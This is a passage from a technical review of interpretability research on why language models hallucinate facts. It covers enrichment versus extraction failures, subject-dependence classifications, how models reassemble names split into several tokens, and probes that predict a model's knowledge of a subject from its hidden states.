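Taking the best rank over all layers makes the test easier to pass by luck. If the MLP outputs contained no information about the answer, its rank in each layer would be random. It would have a 1% chance of reaching the top 1% in any one layer, but over 32 independent layers the chance of reaching it at least once would be 1 − 0.99^32, or about 27%. Real layers aren't independent, and the figure is lower if their rankings tend to move together. At the full 27%, the 22.1% of Llama-2's errors that failed the test would imply that about 30% of its errors had no trace of the right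 answer, some of which passed by chance.

Common answers may also rank in the top 1% for almost any subject. Yu and colleagues' relations include countries, continents and languages, and a token such as "English" could easily rank that high for names that have nothing to do with England. This also affects the comparison behind the rule, because models tend to guess common answers and so are right more often when the right answer is common. Some of the high ranks among correct answers may reflect how common the answers are, rather than anything the model loaded about the subject.

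One control would be to compare the right answer's rank at this subject with its rank at other subjects. Kukreja and colleagues did something similar for attributes in general. They compared a subject's own attributes with those of other subjects, leaving out generic words. With attributes taken from Wikipedia, the preference for the subject's own attributes in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.231 at its peak before the final layer (95% interval 0.178 to 0.285), so MLP outputs contain information specific to the subject. But they also left out the right answer, so their result doesn't show how often the 1% rule sorts errors correctly.

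The rule also treats all layers alike, even though an answer that appears late may be of no use. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), models can often produce the right answer even if they stop processing the name after a fairly early layer. That layer averaged 4.61 in a LLaMA model and 7.97 in a Qwen model, although some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or 20. If Llama-2 is similar, a right answer that first enters the top 1% at layer 28 has probably arrived too late for attention to use it. The rule would classify that error as an extraction hallucination, although the fault occurred earlier.

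The rule can also miss answers that the model did load. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, and the rule leaves out anything that attention adds at the subject. Because the rule checks each MLP output separately, an answer that several layers each support a little could become prominent in the full hidden state without passing the cut-off in any one layer. The cut-off could be too strict, since the answers that GPT-2 extracted in Geva and colleagues' tests had an average rank well outside the top 1%. That rank was measured in the full hidden state, however, rather than in separate MLP outputs.

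Some of these problems hide enrichment failures and others create false ones, so the true shares could be higher or lower than the published ones. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment hallucinations because it lacks general knowledge compared with more recent models, but GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia and still had more than twice its enrichment share. Some of that difference may arise because the two models' query sets differed, or because the lens works less well on GPT-J's MLP outputs.

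A coding error can easily distort readings of this kind. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of answers that models can decode but don't give, originally normalised the final hidden state twice. The top predictions reconstructed from those vectors matched the model's real ones only 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the fix. The study then withdrew its division of models into two types, but it had also changed its prompts and samples, so the error may not be the only reason. Nothing suggests that Yu and colleagues made the same mistake, but the check that exposed it can't be used on a single MLP output in the middle of the network. It needs a real prediction to compare against, which exists only for the final hidden state.

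### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

A year later, in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name, without looking for the right answer. They have since revised the paper under a milder title, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025).

One example from Cheang and colleagues is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which a model might complete with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it comes from a real association, because Obama and Chicago appear together in many texts. They call this an associated hallucination. If a model has no information about someone called Brenda Johnston and outputs that she was born in Portland, the answer has little to do with her name, and they call it an unassociated hallucination.

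The researchers tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 12,293 queries built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each query asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers chose relations like these partly because the answers are hard to guess from the person's name, whereas a model can often guess citizenship that way. They used a program that recognises names, and another language model as a judge, to decide which answers were correct.

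To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they labelled the error associated, and otherwise unassociated.

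| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Unassociated share of errors | 84% | 86% |

The threshold inflates the unassociated share. Because it is an average, many correct answers, perhaps around half, must fall below it. The same rule would label those answers unassociated if they were wrong. The 84% therefore includes errors that depend a fair amount on the name as well as errors that barely depend on it.

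Cheang and colleagues then corrupted the models' hidden states, either at the subject's tokens or at the last position. Both interventions changed the output a lot for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but much less for unassociated hallucinations. The team presents these results as independent support for its categories. The result at the subject's tokens is less independent than it looks, because the subject's hidden states can influence the output only through attention, and the team had already measured what happens without that attention when it sorted the answers.

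Their measurements of the subject's hidden states bear more directly on enrichment. They divided the average length of these vectors for each type of hallucination by the average for correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B the ratio was about 0.99 for associated hallucinations. For unassociated hallucinations it was 0.96 at the first layer and about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. The inputs to the MLP sublayers also lined up less well with the directions those sublayers respond to most strongly. One would expect this if the MLPs had learned little about these people.

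Still, the difference in length is small, and most of it is present at the first layer, before much enrichment can have happened. It could partly come from the tokens that make up unfamiliar names. Cheang and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens in a name instead of measuring the last one. You can't tell from a vector's length which facts it contains, or whether it contains any. The 1% rule, by contrast, is a test for one particular fact and ignores length.

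The link with fame is clearer. The team divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, a measure of popularity. For the least viewed people, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unassociated hallucinations, 5% were correct and 1% were associated hallucinations. For the most viewed, the figures were 34%, 52% and 14%. Associated hallucinations therefore occur mainly with well-known people, but even for that group about 70% of the errors were unassociated.

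The subject also had less effect on the hidden state at the end of the sentence in unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the last-position hidden states of different unassociated hallucinations had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The average was about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations. In unassociated cases, the model seems to respond more to the wording of the question than to the person it is about.

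The team also trained the models to decline questions, with a similar result. After training on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA-3-8B refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated hallucinations, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations produced a refusal rate of only 33% on new questions of the same kind. So the model, like detectors that read its hidden states, was poor at distinguishing associated hallucinations from knowledge.

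In the first version of their paper, Cheang and colleagues concluded that language models don't encode truthfulness in their internal states at all. In the revised version, they make the weaker claim that those states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because some of the detectors did better than chance on associated hallucinations.

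### Where the two classifications agree

Both teams found one group of errors in which the model's hidden state at the subject seems to hold little information, and another in which the model seems to process the name much as it does when it answers correctly. The second group limits how much weak enrichment can explain. If a model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, for example, it may give a wrong answer because that association is too strong, not because the hidden state holds too little information.

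It is tempting to equate enrichment hallucinations with unassociated ones, and extraction hallucinations with associated ones. But the two methods measure different things, and any combination is possible:

| | Right answer reaches the top 1% | Right answer never reaches the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output depends strongly on the subject | The model loads both "Chicago" and "Honolulu" for Obama and picks "Chicago" | The model loads "Chicago" and much else about Obama, but not "Honolulu" |
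| Output depends weakly on the subject | The model guesses "France" for an obscure company, while the right answer, "Spain", ranks high for every company | The model guesses the birthplace of someone it knows nothing about |

Both cases in the right-hand column count as enrichment hallucinations, but the hidden state for Obama lacks one attribute, while the one for the unknown person lacks almost everything. Measuring dependence on the subject can distinguish these failures, but the 1% rule can't. The 1% rule also probably mislabels the lower-left case, because "Spain" ranks high for reasons unrelated to the company. Neither team applied both methods to the same errors, so the number of errors in each box is unknown.

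Enrichment hallucinations made up 22% of Llama-2's errors, while unassociated hallucinations made up 84% of LLaMA-3-8B's. The gap is partly due to Cheang and colleagues' high threshold and probably also to the choice of questions. Countries and languages can rank highly for almost any subject, which moves errors into the extraction group, but few people's fathers have names that would rank highly by default. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often weak enrichment causes errors in general.

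The two studies also differ on how certain the models are. Cheang and colleagues found clearly higher entropy for unassociated hallucinations, because the models spread their probability over many possible names. This matches the first version of Yu and colleagues' paper but not the table in the published version. The difference may again come from the questions, since a model has far fewer options when guessing a continent than when guessing the name of somebody's mother.

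No one appears to have published a rerun of the 1% rule on newer models, so its shares still come from Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. Cheang and colleagues used more recent models, and their results for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 were similar, but both are small open models from 2024. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated their sorting on later or larger models.

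## Names split into several tokens

Weak enrichment could begin before a model looks up any facts. When a name spans several tokens, the model has to identify the person or thing they refer to. If it gets this wrong, the MLP sublayers may add little that is useful. The 1% rule can't pick out such cases, because a model would produce an enrichment hallucination whether it failed to recognise a company's name or recognised the name but had no record of the company's headquarters.

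The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". On its own, "nea" gives almost no clue that the name belongs to a sprinter or an Italian, and many other names and words could end the same way. Attention has to bring in enough information from the earlier tokens to single him out before the MLP sublayers at "nea" can add facts about him. Researchers use the term "detokenization" for combining tokens into one representation of a word or name.

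Where a name splits depends partly on accidents of the tokenizer's vocabulary. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama-2, which splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Models usually handle both spellings, so they must have some way of recognising the same word when it is split differently.

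### How a model reassembles a word

The most detailed account comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They used common English words that the model's vocabulary contains whole but that an experimenter can also feed in as pieces. "Poor", for example, can be one token or "po" followed by "or". The whole word supplies a reference, because if the model has put the pieces together, its hidden state at "or" should come to resemble its hidden state for "poor". Busigin and Pinter call this resemblance canonicity:

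`canonicity = cos(x_split, x_whole)`

Here `x_split` is the hidden state at the last piece, `x_whole` is the hidden state at the single token, and `cos` is their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction). In Llama-2-7B, their main model, they took both vectors near the end of the network.

The model was more likely to make the same next-token prediction after a split word as after the whole word when the split had higher canonicity. Llama-2's top prediction was the same for 78% of splits in the top fifth by canonicity and 24% in the bottom fifth. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model still predicted continuations such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

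To find out which sublayers make a split succeed, Busigin and Pinter paired words whose split succeeded with words whose split failed. The two words in a pair shared either their last piece, such as "po|or" (a success) and "err|or" (a failure), or their first piece, such as "fo|lder" (a success) and "fo|od" (a failure). They then patched a sublayer's output at the last piece from the successful word into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

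In the pairs that share "or", the last position starts out identical for both words, so any difference must come through attention. Patching the attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single output. In the pairs that share "fo", attention brings in almost the same information for both words, and patching its output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

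Patching changed the model's predictions as well as its hidden states. In the pairs with a shared last piece, the failed split's top prediction matched the successful word's in 3.5% of cases before the attention patch and 27.6% after it. The successful split itself matched in 60.4%. A patch from an unrelated word raised the failed split's figure only to 3.9%. In ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same attention patch had about an eighth of the effect it had on split words, so the result doesn't just reflect how early attention treats any neighbouring tokens.

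Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, but the depth varied a lot. The table gives the first layer (counting from zero) at which the hidden state at the last piece carried enough to close 80% of the gap:

| Model | Layers | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
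| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Positional encoding, the way a model represents the order of its tokens, was the only architectural feature that correlated with these differences. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, took longer than models that encode relative distance in attention. Busigin and Pinter suggest that the second kind can find the previous token in a single step, but they haven't tested this explanation.

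If names work the same way, GPT-2 XL would finish assembling a four-token name such as Pietro Mennea at about layer 17, which leaves fewer layers for adding facts. GPT-J, which uses the same vocabulary, would finish by about layer 5. Nobody has shown that this delay makes GPT-2 XL worse at recalling facts about people with long names, though it would be easy to check.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the attention stage in GPT-2's weights. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, they separated the first layer's attention scores into parts that depend on tokens and parts that depend on positions, without running the model on any text. The position parts give nearby tokens higher scores. In one attention head, the part that compares tokens gives higher scores to pairs that belong together. For "Jackson", the highest-scoring earlier tokens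 were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The analysis covers names, which Busigin and Pinter's main experiments don't, but it covers only the gathering of tokens. Whether GPT-2 then distinguishes Peter Jackson, the film director, from Michael Jackson, the singer, depends on what its MLP sublayers do next.

Busigin and Pinter's method can't show whether names work this way, because it requires a single-token version of the word, and "Pietro Mennea" has none. They list proper names, rare words and technical terms as open cases, and note that detokenization arguably matters most for these. The twelve models also include no Qwen models, in which Choe and colleagues found that early attention mattered more even when the subject was a single token.

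### How often recovery fails

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied both words that exist as single tokens and words that don't. They started with an artificial case, splitting single-token words from Wikipedia text at random and comparing the hidden state at the last piece with the starting vectors of the whole vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, the original word was the closest match in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. At the best layer, the figure was just over 80%. With typing errors instead of clean splits, it was about 40%.

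Words that always span several tokens have no starting vector of their own to compare a hidden state against, so Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model could repeat them. They took the hidden state at a word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt asking the model to repeat the word. Llama-2 reproduced 64% of the words from hidden states in layers 5 to 7, and 77.4% from at least one layer.

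Kaplan and colleagues take this remainder as a hint that the model's internal vocabulary lacks some words. That's a reasonable guess, but the model could also recognise a word and still fail the test, because it must then spell the word from a single vector in an unfamiliar place. A hidden state could contain the meaning of "antibiotics" without enough detail to produce every token in order. The 22.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many words the model fails to understand, let alone how many questions about them it gets wrong.

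A separate experiment shows that the hidden state at the last piece also reflects whether the pieces form a real word. Kaplan and colleagues made nonsense words by shuffling the pieces of real ones, keeping typical beginnings first and typical endings last. Using the hidden state at the last piece in a middle layer, a simple classifier distinguished real words from nonsense with 89% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 61% at the second-last piece, so the signal seems to depend on the model having the complete word.

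The two teams disagree about how the MLP sublayers combine the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues describe the process as retrieving a stored word. For 85% of the words they examined, an MLP output that favoured the whole word appeared before the word became readable in the hidden state. Busigin and Pinter reject this description because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP output up or down. That seems weak evidence against retrieval. They scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, so even if the MLP had retrieved a whole vector, adding more or less of that vector could change canonicity gradually.

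### What happens to names

For names, combining the tokens may be hard to separate from looking up facts. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes sentences such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. A name's individual tokens are often useless for this task, since "Adam Smith" shares one token with "Adam Driver" and another with "Will Smith".

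The Google DeepMind team concluded that early attention gathers the tokens of the name at its last position. Five early MLP sublayers then turn them into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. When the researchers isolated these sublayers and fed them a sum of vectors for the name's tokens, the reduced network still gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

The team's simplest hypothesis was that single neurons (elements of the MLP's intermediate vector) do the whole lookup in one step. A neuron might respond only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and add "basketball" directly to the hidden state. The five sublayers could then work side by side, each handling some of the athletes without needing another's output. But recall got worse when the team cut the connections between the sublayers. They also couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons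 or to any one layer.

Even with the one-step hypothesis rejected, Nanda and colleagues found no clear intermediate stage at which the model has identified the athlete but not yet retrieved the sport, and they suspect that there may be none. They recommend treating the early layers as one large lookup table that maps a name to a vector containing many attributes. If they are right, there may be no point in the network at which an experimenter could check whether the model has recognised Mennea before it adds anything about him. They studied only athletes' sports in one fairly small model, and warn that their account of factual recall in general is an extrapolation.

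Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict the current token and its neighbours. For most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after several layers. At the last token of a subject's name, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for instance, the model seems to replace information about the separate words with a representation of the films. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, and they saw it for subjects in CounterFact, names in Wikipedia articles and ordinary words split into several tokens.

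Erasure fits the idea that models treat a familiar name as a unit, but the evidence is indirect because the probes may miss token information that has only changed form. The effect is also hard to use as a test for individual names. The team used a score based on erasure to list the units that Llama-2 recognises, and the list contained fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text.

The bigger gap for explaining wrong answers is that Feucht and colleagues kept only CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly. They describe their analysis as limited to known entities and propose looking at invented towns and people who aren't famous. Weaker erasure for those names would suggest that the model isn't combining their tokens into a unit, but it wouldn't show that better combining would produce the right answers.

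### Does the last token hold the whole name?

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested obscure and famous names together. They took names of people, places and organisations from a collection of news text, where 87% of the names had two or more tokens. For each name, they extracted the hidden state at the last token and gave it back to the same model as input, along with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. They did this with Pythia models of several sizes and three of Microsoft's Phi models.

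| | Without the original text | With the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Names | up to 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token sequences | 9% | 19% |

The figures are the highest shares of exact matches. All but the 65% come from Phi-2, which reached 64% on names without the text. The low scores for random sequences show that the model handles names differently and doesn't simply keep a record of recent tokens that it can read back for any text.

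Some of the 65% involves no detokenization, though. Phi-2 could write out 33% of the names from the starting vector of the last token alone, before any layer had processed the text. Some names are a single token, and others have an ending distinctive enough to identify the rest. The rise from 33% to 64% by the middle layers is more informative.

How easily a name could be rebuilt depended more on how often it appeared in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, than on how many tokens it had. Common names tend to have fewer tokens, but a long, common name was easier to rebuild than a short, rare one. By this measure, how often people write about Mennea matters more than the four tokens in his name.

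Morand and colleagues argue that the gap between 65% and 93% shows that the hidden state at the last token doesn't generally contain the whole name. They present this as a challenge to Geva and colleagues, among others, who use the hidden state at that position to determine what a model has loaded about a subject.

The model reproduces names much better when it can copy them from the text, which shows that the last hidden state often lacks enough detail to spell them out. But recalling a fact doesn't require reproducing the name. Exact matching also counts some harmless answers as failures. In one case the model received the hidden state for "Rangoon" and wrote "Yangon", another name for the same city, which suggests that it had identified the place correctly.

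Another of their experiments provides some evidence against the objection. When they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a name, the model became better at writing the name out. They then trained a linear map from a landmark's hidden state to its country's, using 50 landmarks whose countries the model knew. The map gave the right country for 74% of new landmarks with the last token's hidden state, but did worse with the averaged hidden states. So the last token seems to contain less information about the spelling but to be more useful for retrieving facts, as the recall account would predict.

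The objection has more force for rare names. Some of the failures in Phi-2 kept the right kind of person but lost the individual:

| Name in the text | Name the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Ole Einar Bjorndalen | Bjorn Dæhlie |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone |
| Michael Cornwell | Mark Calwell |
| David Boon | J. Boon |

Bjørndalen and Dæhlie are both Norwegian skiers, and Mancini and Mazzone both worked in Italian football. A hidden state that fits either skier could support correct answers about nationality and wrong ones about birthplace. The wrong answers would be of the right type but true of somebody else, as expected from weak enrichment. Morand and colleagues didn't ask the model any questions about these people, so the link to wrong answers is only a guess.

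In normal use, the model also isn't restricted to the last token. Later layers can attend to "Men" and "Piet" directly, which may reduce the need to pack the full name into one vector. A single vector does have room for it, since Morand and colleagues could train one from scratch to encode almost any name of reasonable length. In Geva and colleagues' tests of correct answers, the last token alone was usually enough, but when it holds less information, the model may rely more on the earlier tokens.

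### Does incomplete detokenization cause wrong answers?

A direct test would start with a fact stored in the model. The experimenter would show that the model failed to combine the tokens of the subject's name in a particular prompt, repair only that step, and check whether the model then produced the right answer. None of these studies does this for names.

Busigin and Pinter come closest. Their patches repaired part of the detokenization process and moved the next-token predictions in the right direction. But the predictions were continuations of ordinary words, such as "household" or "income" after "median", and Busigin and Pinter didn't ask the model any factual questions. Their method could be extended to some facts, because many country names and surnames are single tokens. For example, one could give a model "France" in two pieces and ask for the capital. If the model answered correctly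 with the whole name but incorrectly with the pieces, then it had learned the fact and the split made it inaccessible. One would still need to show that the same thing happens with names that the model always receives in pieces.

The team also trained a probe to predict from an early layer whether a split will succeed. In Llama-2-7B, it ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in ordinary text, though leaving out the middle 60% of cases made the task easier. In principle, researchers could use such a probe to test whether people's names with low scores lead to more wrong answers. But a probe trained on common words may not work on names, and without a single-token version of the name there is no independent way to check its scores.

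Statistical evidence on whole questions is easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) compared correct and incorrect answers from four models on seven tasks, including factual questions about geography. For Phi, Mistral and Qwen, the questions answered incorrectly contained significantly more words split into several tokens. Llama showed no such effect, and if anything the questions it got wrong contained fewer split words. The total number of tokens in the question did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers for any of the four models, so question length alone doesn't explain the result.

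Rare place names are more likely to split, and training data also contains fewer facts about those places, so either could explain the wrong answers. Pawar and colleagues' most successful measure makes the two explanations harder to separate, because it penalizes a split word more when the model assigns its pieces a low probability in context. An obscure name will usually get a high penalty even if the model combines its tokens well. The researchers claim only a correlation, and they call bad tokenization one of many causes of errors, "and that too a weak cause".

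The best way to separate the two explanations is to change how a name is split while keeping the person the same. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) did something like this with names in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. They asked models whether two names belong to one person, as "George Eliot" and "Mary Anne Evans" do. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs when the names were in Latin letters but only 8.5% when they were in Devanagari.

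Gopal and colleagues tested whether heavy splitting explains a model's worse performance on names written in Devanagari. These names averaged 16.5 tokens in Qwen, compared with 5.7 for the usual Latin forms. Converting them to Latin letters with five automatic methods lowered the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens. This removed between half and four fifths of the difference in length but didn't reliably improve the model's answers. When they inserted the usual Latin spellings by the same procedure, performance rose to the level of the Latin condition.

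The automatic methods also changed the spelling, producing "gamdhi" for Gandhi and "jorja iliyata" for George Eliot. They matched the usual Latin form for fewer than 5% of names. Any benefit from shorter names could have disappeared because the model had rarely or never seen those spellings. The researchers point out that a cleaner experiment would use correct but unusual Latin spellings.

Some other results from Gopal and colleagues support the splitting explanation. Names that split more heavily in Devanagari gained slightly more from the switch to Latin script (a correlation of 0.146 in the Marathi data). They also gave Qwen a Devanagari name on its own and checked whether its hidden state was closer to that name's Latin form than to 600 others. The correct Latin form was closest for 41.0% of names with ten tokens or fewer, but for only 16.8% of names with more than twenty. They conclude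 that the reductions in splitting they tried did not restore performance, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. They measured performance by giving the model both names and asking for a yes or no, which is a different task from recalling a birthplace or an employer.

These results suggest that the number of tokens doesn't fully explain the errors. They don't rule out incomplete detokenization, because a model could assemble a familiar name from many tokens and fail on an unfamiliar spelling that has only a few. Kaplan and colleagues' results with typing errors support this possibility, as does Morand and colleagues' finding that frequency matters more than length. A long name may be hard for a model mainly because those tokens rarely appeared together in its training data.

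## Reading what a model knows about a subject from its hidden states

If a model's early and middle layers add little information about a subject at the end of a rarely mentioned name, researchers should be able to detect the shortage there before the model answers any question. Several teams have tried this and can predict fairly well which subjects a model will get wrong. It is less clear whether they are detecting the shortage itself, because a model usually has the most information about the names that appeared most often in its training data, and a method that detected only how familiar a name is could also predict errors well.

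### Predicting accuracy from the name alone

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities). It takes the hidden state at the last subject token and predicts what share of questions about that subject the model will answer correctly. The model receives only the words "This document describes" followed by the subject's name, so the wording of a question can't affect the probe's prediction.

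The input comes from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the network (layers 23 to 25 of 32 in Llama-2-7B). A hidden state is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in that model. For each entry in the list, Gottesman and Geva rescale the values so that the lowest among their subjects becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then average the three layers. The probe is

`f(z) = σ(θ · z)`

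Here `z` is the averaged list and `θ` is a list of weights, one for each entry in `z`. The function `σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))` converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the model's actual accuracy.

Take the made-up singer Lena Marsh again, and suppose that hidden states had only three entries. At layer 23 her first entry is 1.4, and the values for all subjects run from −2 to 3, so it rescales to (1.4 + 2) / 5 = 0.68. The other numbers are also invented:

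| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, rescaled | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Layer 24, rescaled | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Layer 25, rescaled | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Average × weight | 1.40 | −0.60 | −1.20 |

The last row adds up to −0.40, and σ(−0.40) is about 0.40, so the probe predicts that the model will answer 40% of questions about her correctly. The prediction is exact if the model gets any two out of five questions right. Gottesman and Geva acknowledge that a score of 55% for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. KEEN can therefore test for weak enrichment only in the broad sense, where the hidden state lacks most information about the subject.

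For the main test, they took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a public question collection, and generated about five questions for each from Wikidata. The questions covered 42 relations, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace. They trained the probe on 2,223 subjects and tested it on 694 others, so it couldn't succeed by memorising individual names. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the test subjects:

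| Model | Wikipedia page views | Last MLP output | Last attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The two middle columns come from the same kind of probe, trained on a single sublayer's output in the last layer. KEEN's lead over them isn't surprising, because one sublayer's output is only the latest addition to the hidden state, which also includes everything earlier layers added.

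A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 means that the probe accounts for between a third and almost half of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Even a perfect probe's correlation would be well below 1, because five questions give only a rough measure of a model's accuracy on a subject. A model that would answer half of all possible questions about someone correctly still has a 37.5% chance of getting either at most one or at least four out of five right. KEEN's predictions tend to be too high for subjects on which the model's accuracy is low and too low for those on which it is highest.

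Gottesman and Geva also applied this method to free text, training probes to predict the share of accurate claims in a model-written biography. The predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.66 for Vicuna-13B and up to 0.77 for Pythia 12B. Probes trained only on the question data predicted biography accuracy with a correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that they detect something about the subject that isn't specific to one set of questions.

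### How much of this is popularity?

KEEN's correlations are about twice those of page views, but that comparison understates how informative page views are. Gottesman and Geva used a correlation that measures how well points fit a straight line, and the few subjects with enormous numbers of views distort it. In a footnote, they report that using the logarithm of page views instead raised the correlation for Vicuna's biographies from 0.37 to 0.65, against 0.66 for KEEN. Judging by the published p-values, that test covered only about 40 people, far too few to tell the two apart. They report that KEEN stayed ahead in every other comparison but don't give the figures, so the size of its advantage over the logarithm of page views on the question data is unknown.

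The probe may also have learned which kinds of subject are easy. The dataset mixes films, people, towns and sports teams, and the questions depend on the kind of subject. For example, the questions are about director and genre for a film, but about the team for a footballer. If a model does better on films than on people, a probe could score well by telling films from people, and page views wouldn't capture that.

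A version of the probe that uses logit-lens scores for just 50 tokens gives some sign of this. "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" were among the tokens that raised the predicted accuracy. Pythia 12B answered 35% of questions correctly for the average subject but 75% for the football club AC Milan, which had a high score for "Players". Gottesman and Geva interpret such tokens, perhaps rightly, as markers of topics that the model knows well. It would help to know KEEN's correlation among films alone, or among people alone.

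The tokens that lowered the prediction give the enrichment account more support. Many were numbers, abbreviations or fragments such as "imi" and "ac", and they ranked higher in the hidden states of subjects about which the model got every question wrong. One would expect this if the early layers had added little information about those subjects. However, even meaningful tokens may not correspond to facts about the subject. For example, "Senator" scored highly in Chelsea Clinton's hidden state, but it was her mother who held that office.

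A training experiment provides better evidence that KEEN measures more than fame. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, and then applied the probe they had already trained. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 16 percentage points and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. The subject's page views hadn't changed, so the probe must have detected a change in the model. But the paragraphs also repeated the subject's name many times, which would make the name more familiar to the model in addition to teaching it facts. The experiment lacked a control model trained on text that repeats the name equally often but gives no facts about the subject.

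Fine-tuning also made the model worse at questions about other subjects, while those subjects' KEEN scores hardly changed. Gottesman and Geva examined 85 such cases after one fine-tuning run. Average accuracy had fallen from 50% to 24%, but the average score had risen slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49. They took the subject's hidden states from layers 20 to 23 and inserted them near the end of the network, skipping the layers in between. Average accuracy returned almost to its original level. They conclude that the facts were still in the hidden states and that the later layers were suppressing them.

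The scoring probably exaggerates the recovery because it counted a question as correct if inserting the hidden states from any of the four layers produced the right answer. For a subject named "Recovery", the procedure raised accuracy to 50%, but the model's accuracy before any fine-tuning was only 17%, so some of the gain must come from something other than restoring lost answers. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can answer wrongly despite a high KEEN score when the fault lies in later layers.

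### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of recognition inside the hidden state. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors chosen from a large learned list:

`x ≈ a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + ... + a_n d_n + b`

Here `x` is the hidden state and `b` is a constant vector. Each `d_j` is a fixed direction, and `a_j` is its strength in `x`, which is zero for most directions. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero strengths. Because few directions are active at once, many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers call these directions features.

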